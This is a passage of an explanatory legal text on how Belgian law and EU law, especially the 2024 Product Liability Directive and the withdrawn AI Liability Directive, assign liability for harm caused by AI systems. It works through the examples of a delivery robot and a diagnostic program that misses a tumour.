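The custodian is the person who has the power to direct and control the thing without being subordinate to anyone else, so an employee who steers the robot for the pharmacy does not qualify. The law presumes that the owner is the custodian unless the owner proves that somebody else is. This presumption helps the victim when several companies are involved. If the manufacturer monitors the robot remotely, changes its software overnight and can stop it at any moment, the pharmacy might well argue that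 the manufacturer had control. But the pharmacy must prove this, and the passer-by can first claim compensation from the party whose name is on the robot.

Book 6 changed the meaning of "defect". Courts used to look for an abnormal characteristic that could cause harm, which meant comparing the thing with a normal example of its type. De Bruyne and colleagues asked in their slides what the "model" for this comparison would be when an AI system is defective. A normal example may be hard to identify, since two identical robots may behave differently after learning on different streets, and a whole series may share the same fault. A thing is now defective if, because of one of its characteristics, it does not offer the safety that people may legitimately expect in the circumstances. The legislature took this test from product liability so that "defect" would mean the same under both sets of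 rules.

This definition makes the pharmacy case easier for the passer-by. She does not have to find the error in the software if she can persuade the court that a robot is not as safe as people may expect when it swerves into someone standing still in daylight. If she had stepped backwards into the robot's path too late for any machine to stop, the robot would not be defective and she would probably lose under both rules.

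The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the robot hits one person in a million deliveries, while bicycle couriers hit ten. People might legitimately expect a machine to be safer than a courier, which this robot is, or they might expect it never to drive into a person who is standing still. Article 6.16 does not settle which expectation counts. If a court treated a good average safety record as enough, victims would lose much of the help that strict liability offers them.

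De Rey notes that the custodian's liability covers only tangible things, so it is uncertain how far it applies to damage caused by AI systems. A robot is tangible, and if bad software makes it dangerous, the victim can argue that the robot itself is defective. It is much harder to apply the rule to a chatbot that gives harmful advice. The accidents at the start of Chapter 14 all involve physical machines, which makes the custodian's liability look more widely useful than it is. Someone wrongly rejected by recruitment software will normally have to prove fault. The debate continues in Belgium, where *Zaakaansprakelijkheid en artificiële intelligentie (AI) in het Belgisch recht* (2026), an article in *Computerrecht*, is about liability for things and AI.

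### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have helped people who have to prove fault. A victim could have asked the provider or user of a high-risk system for the relevant evidence and, if they refused, asked a court to order them to disclose it. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that they had breached their duty of care, though they could still rebut this. The directive would also have made it easier to link a fault to what the AI system did.

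These rights had limits. Before bringing a claim, a victim would have needed enough facts and evidence to make it plausible, and Schollaert and De Bruyne saw a danger that this would put the whole burden back on the victim. The directive would also not have covered people who caused damage by following an AI system's advice. If a car wrongly indicated that the road was not frozen, and the driver skidded into a group of cyclists, the cyclists would have had to rely on ordinary fault rules against the driver. The Commission reasoned that a human decision had caused the damage, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI. Schollaert and De Bruyne wanted the directive to cover these cases too, partly because excluding them might encourage people to follow AI advice blindly.

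They were especially critical of the term "duty of care". It suggests the general standard of carefulness, but the proposal defined it as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law, which sounds more like a specific rule. The definition also covered only standards meant to prevent damage. Many Belgian lawyers see the general standard only as a way to judge behaviour afterwards, so on a literal reading the directive might not have covered it. Finally, the proposal listed rights such as property among the legal interests that could be damaged. In Belgian law, however, infringing a right is a fault, and damage is the consequence. If someone uses an AI system to destroy a computer, the fault is the infringement of the owner's property right and the damage is the lost value of the computer.

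The last objection affects what a victim has to prove. The proposal also left it unclear whether a breach of the duty of care required foreseeable damage, as it does in Belgium, and whether national law could still require the subjective element of fault. Book 6 seems to have removed the second problem on 1 January 2025. A few weeks later, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal.

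According to De Rey, the Commission's reason was that it foresaw no agreement. The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. This political judgment does not mean that victims no longer need help with proof.

One objection to the withdrawal is that regulation in advance is not enough. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) made this argument in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* before the Commission gave up the proposal, but it also applies to the rules that remain. They think the AI Act's advance risk assessments become less adequate as systems grow more autonomous and unpredictable, and that companies need the prospect of paying compensation as an incentive to make AI safe. They also considered the directive's help with proof too weak and favoured moving towards strict liability. From their point of view, the withdrawal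 is a loss mainly if nothing stronger replaces the directive.

A more practical objection is that other EU rules leave out some kinds of damage. The revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone who misses out on a job because of biased software must therefore rely on national law, usually has to prove fault, and cannot use the disclosure rules that the Commission had proposed. Belgian judges can order a party to produce evidence and, in exceptional cases, shift the burden of proof, so the lack of those rules matters less in Belgium than it might elsewhere. But a fixed presumption would have been more useful to a victim deciding whether to sue than a power that a judge may or may not exercise.

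De Rey suggests that the Belgian legislature may have left AI out of Book 6 partly because of the prospect of EU legislation, which the EU later abandoned. Parliament could add a regime for AI to the new code's chapter on special liability regimes, which so far contains only product liability.

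## When does the producer pay, and what if the cause cannot be traced?

A victim who cannot prove that the user of an AI system was at fault may still have a claim against its producer. Suppose a hospital in Liège uses a program that reads lung scans and marks suspicious spots for the radiologist. On one patient's scan, neither the program nor the radiologist finds anything. Ten months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan. The program did not crash or show an error message. The radiologist was as careful as most radiologists would have been, so the patient wants the producer to pay.

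Product liability is strict, so her case depends on whether the program was defective, not on whether the maker was careless. Chapter 14 covers what counts as a product, when it is defective, who its producer is and what defences the producer has. The law on these points is changing in December 2026.

### The old rules and the new

The 1985 directive still governs products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. Belgium implemented it through an act of 25 February 1991, which is now part of the Civil Code. The new directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), governs products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, it covered only products launched after 9 December, so neither directive covered a product launched on that day.

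A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, so a patient could still sue under the old rules in 2036 over a program sold in November 2026.

Belgium started late on transposing the new rules, though many member states had not started by the summer. The federal government approved a preliminary draft bill on 18 July 2026 and sent it to the Council of State, which advises on legislation. The prime minister's office describes the bill as a partial transposition in *Omzetting van de Europese richtlijn betreffende de aansprakelijkheid voor gebrekkige producten* (FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister, 2026). Maistriaux, Vandenbussche and Hambückers (2026) report in *Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive* that the bill had not yet reached parliament in August, but they saw no sign that Belgium would miss the deadline of 9 December. No adopted act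 could be found by early December.

If Belgium is late, a patient cannot rely on the new directive directly against a private company, because directives bind states. Belgian judges would have to interpret the existing code in line with the directive as far as the code's wording allows. That could help with a disputed definition, but judges could hardly create all the new evidence rules this way.

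### Is a program a product?

The Belgian act covers only tangible movable goods. De Bruyne and Ooms (2025) note in *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, citing Chapter 14, that a program consists of intangible data and instructions. The maker may therefore argue that the act does not cover the program. It may also argue that it provides a service, for example if the hospital uploads its scans to the maker's server and pays by the month.

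Belgian lawyers disagree about how serious this obstacle is. De Bruyne and Ooms call the position unclear and note that neither the Court of Cassation nor the EU Court of Justice has ruled on it. By contrast, the Association Henri Capitant (2025), a lawyers' association, writes in its report on Belgium that lawyers accept that the act applies to software, and that recent scholarship does not seem to question this for AI. The 1985 directive gives the association's view some support because it covers movables without requiring them to be tangible. But it mentions electricity separately, which suggests that its drafters did not think "movables" automatically included intangible things.

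Whether software counts as a product matters less when it is built into a machine, because bad software can make the machine itself defective, as it can under the custodian's liability. The lung program is separate from the scanner, so the patient's product liability claim depends on software being a product in its own right.

The European Union has now settled this in her favour by including software in the definition of a product, whether or not the maker charges for it. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the maker built its program on such an open-source model, the patient could not sue the volunteers who developed the model, but she could still sue the maker, which is liable for the components it integrates. De Bruyne and Ooms call the inclusion of software "rather surprising, yet essential".

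### When is a missed tumour a defect?

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the same test for a defect now applies to the custodian's liability. Courts look at the expectations of the public or the product's intended users, so this patient's own expectations do not matter. Under the old rules, courts consider how the maker presented the product, which uses were foreseeable and when it reached the market, among other things.

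The way a maker presents its product can help either side in a liability claim. Companies often market medical robots as safer than the alternatives, which raises expectations. De Bruyne and Ooms, again citing Chapter 14, add that warnings may reduce a maker's risk, though it is uncertain how technical those warnings are allowed to be. For example, a radiologist might understand a table of error rates in the manual, but the patient will not see it.

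Deciding what to compare the program with is harder. Every method of finding tumours misses some, so one miss does not prove a defect. In their slides, De Bruyne and colleagues mention a "reference" AI system as a possible standard. But showing that a rival program would have found the tumour is not enough, because the new directive does not allow a court to call a product defective only because a better one exists. Comparing the program with radiologists raises the same difficulty as comparing the delivery robot with bicycle couriers, since the program might do better overall and still miss tumours that any radiologist would have noticed.

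The patient's best argument is probably that the program repeatedly makes the same kind of error. If tests showed that it often missed tumours close to the heart, and the maker had not warned hospitals, a court could find it defective even if its average accuracy was excellent.

The European Union kept the test of legitimate expectations, but a product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after its launch, and when it left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than the launch. So if the program learns from the hospital's scans and gets worse at finding tumours, the maker gains little by showing that the program worked well on delivery.

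Under another new factor, if a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" fails to do so, this counts towards a finding of defect. The patient could compare the lung program to a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire. The maker would answer that the program only gives information to a doctor, whose job it is to prevent damage. The directive does not settle whether this factor covers such a program.

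### Which company is the producer?

Suppose the maker sells the program under its own name, but an American company supplied the underlying model, several hospitals supplied the scans used to train it, and another company runs the server and installs updates. Under both directives, the patient can sue the maker without knowing which of the others caused the error.

The European Union has also given her more possible defendants:

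- the manufacturer of a defective component, which may be software or a digital service that the product needs in order to work
- the importer or authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU or, if there is neither, the company that stores and dispatches the product
- a distributor that cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request
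- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service

The last group might include the hospital, if it retrained the program on its own scans without the maker's consent. The hospitals that supplied the training data are the hardest to classify. A component can be intangible, but it has to be integrated into the product, and lawyers could dispute whether a scan is still part of a model trained on it.

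When several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. The maker cannot pay her less by arguing that the radiologist should have seen the tumour, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability. Her own fault can reduce it, for instance if she ignored two letters calling her back for another scan.

### What defences does the producer have?

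Under the 1985 directive, a producer escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This makes sense for a bicycle damaged after it was bought, but a program may change every week. De Bruyne and colleagues raised the possibility of removing this defence for AI systems. They also suggested that a far-reaching enough update could count as a new product.

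The European Union kept the defence but excluded defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control, including defects caused by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates. The maker of the lung program could hardly use the defence while it still had a connection to the hospital's computers. It might have a better case if the hospital had disconnected the program and refused every update.

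A producer can also avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Even the maker of a neural network may be unable to explain why it overlooked a tumour, but a company can discover a defect without being able to explain it. For example, running the program on a thousand scans with known tumours could show that it misses those close to the heart, without showing why. If such a test was possible, the defence should fail, even if this particular maker never thought of running it.

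The defence is stronger when an error appears only in a rare combination of circumstances, or only after months of learning. Even then, the test under the new directive covers what people could have discovered both at the product's launch and while the maker controlled it.

Member states may restrict this defence for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. Belgium could therefore try to make producers of diagnostic software pay even for defects that nobody could have found. Producers can spread that cost over all their customers, which a patient cannot do. But insurers may find the risk hard to price, and small companies might stop selling in Belgium.

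### How can the patient prove a defect?

Under both directives, the patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The new directive contains a presumption of defect for obvious malfunctions, which would help the victim of a robot that catches fire, but probably not this patient. De Bruyne and Ooms quote the French scholar Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, who says that when an AI tool gives a wrong diagnosis, "there is no obvious malfunctioning" on which to base such a presumption.

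Other parts of the European Union's new rules help her more. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the maker must disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as test results and the records of her scan. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which partly addresses a concern Schollaert and De Bruyne had about the AI Liability Directive.

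The court presumes that the program was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, or if the program did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.

A maker that cooperates and has followed the rules may still face a third presumption, in Article 10(4). It applies if the patient has excessive difficulty proving her case, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. If an expert runs the program on 200 similar scans and it misses a third of the tumours, that could be enough, even though nobody has explained the error. The maker can rebut all these presumptions, for example by showing that the expert used an outdated version of the program.

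De Bruyne and Ooms discuss the Commission's 2022 draft, in which this rule was Article 9(4). The draft also required the patient to show that the product contributed to her damage. The adopted text no longer requires this separately, which makes the presumption easier to use.

### Damage and causation

The patient can claim for her injury and the resulting financial losses, such as treatment costs and lost income. She can claim for pain as far as Belgian law allows. The European Union has also expressly included medically recognised psychological harm.

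The program could also make the opposite mistake and mark a healthy man's scan. If surgeons then removed part of his lung, he would have a claim. If a second scan showed he was healthy after a week of worry, he probably would not have one, because ordinary worry is not a medical condition. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses, since it covers only damage suffered by natural persons.

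The patient has to show that the program's error led to the missed treatment, but the radiologist might have dismissed the spot even if the program had marked it. The hospital's own system might also have caused the error by compressing the image so much that the tumour became hard to see. Courts can consider such foreseeable effects when they judge whether the program was defective, so a maker that knows hospitals compress images should design the program to handle compressed scans. If the hospital alone caused the error, the patient would need to sue the hospital instead and would normally have to prove its fault.

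The other problem is whether treatment ten months earlier would have helped. That would be just as uncertain if a human had read the scan alone. If the patient proves a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the new directive presumes that the defect caused it. The growth of an untreated tumour seems typical of a program that misses tumours, but the maker could still rebut this by showing that this tumour was incurable from the start.

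Under Belgian law, a patient can also receive compensation for losing a chance of recovery. If earlier treatment would have given her a 40% chance, she might receive part of her damages. It is less clear whether a lost chance counts as personal injury under the directive.

### Should the AI system itself be liable?

Chapter 14 ends its analysis with about two pages on legal personality for AI systems. In their slides, De Bruyne and colleagues list legal personality as one possible answer to the heavy burden of proof, along with a lighter or reversed burden and strict liability. The contract law chapter discusses whether software could make agreements in its own name. In tort, legal personality would let the patient sue the lung program itself.

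The main attraction of making the program a legal person is that the victim would always know whom to sue. The law could require the companies behind the program to pay into a fund, and she could claim against it without finding out which of them had made the mistake. She might also be compensated when none of them could have prevented the harm. The program would not need to be conscious to be a legal person, since companies are legal persons too.

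However, the program would own only what those companies gave it, and once the fund ran out, they could claim their own responsibility had ended. If the law can make them pay into a fund, it can also make them buy insurance, without creating a new legal person. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, whose 2017 article De Bruyne and Ooms cite, argue that such "electronic persons" would be difficult to hold accountable. The title of *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023), an article in the *Tort Law Review*, reflects a similar worry that people's role will be overlooked.

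Giving the program legal personality would also do little to help the patient prove her case. She would know whom to sue, but would still have to show that the program was defective or had fallen below some standard. If the law removed that requirement, she would benefit from the stricter liability, which a legislature could impose on the maker without making the program a legal person. The new directive further weakens the case for personality because it normally gives her a defendant in the EU.

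### De Bruyne's later assessments

*The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing, 2023) evaluated the Commission's two proposals of 2022. De Bruyne and Ooms draw on that article for their main criticism of the reforms, which is that national judges will have to interpret terms such as "substantial", "relevant" and "proportionate". Judges will follow their own legal traditions, so the results may differ between countries. For instance, a patient in Liège might obtain all the maker's test results, while a patient in another country, harmed by the same program, gets only a summary.

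De Bruyne and Ooms accept that this gives member states some flexibility, but doubt that it will produce the legal certainty the reforms are supposed to bring. They want judges to learn how AI works and what risks it carries. They also recommend policy prototyping, trying out rules before adopting them.

In another 2023 article, De Bruyne and Dheu argued that recommendations about AI liability are often too simple because each decision requires further choices. Their two examples are the burden of proof and strict liability. A legislature that wants to reverse the burden of proof still has to decide which systems and defendants the reversal would cover.

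The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* presents the product liability rules as a fair balance between consumers and producers. Schollaert and De Bruyne summarise the aims of the 2022 proposal as giving companies enough certainty to invest in new products and giving victims fair compensation. Open terms can serve both aims. If the directive had fixed a maximum error rate for diagnostic software, the figure would probably have been out of date before the directive applied.

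The adopted text also limits the differences that De Bruyne and his co-authors fear. Member states may not make their rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. They must publish judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect these in a public database. The Commission must also evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030. These measures should gradually help courts agree on what counts as a defect. They will probably do less to make decisions about evidence consistent, because whether a patient faces "excessive difficulties" depends heavily on the facts of her case and on what the judge understands about AI.

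The EU may still add to these rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over bringing back separate liability rules for AI. A Green member remarked, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." An exploding charger has obviously malfunctioned, but it is much harder to prove that a missed tumour was due to a defect. The same month, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. These include the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.
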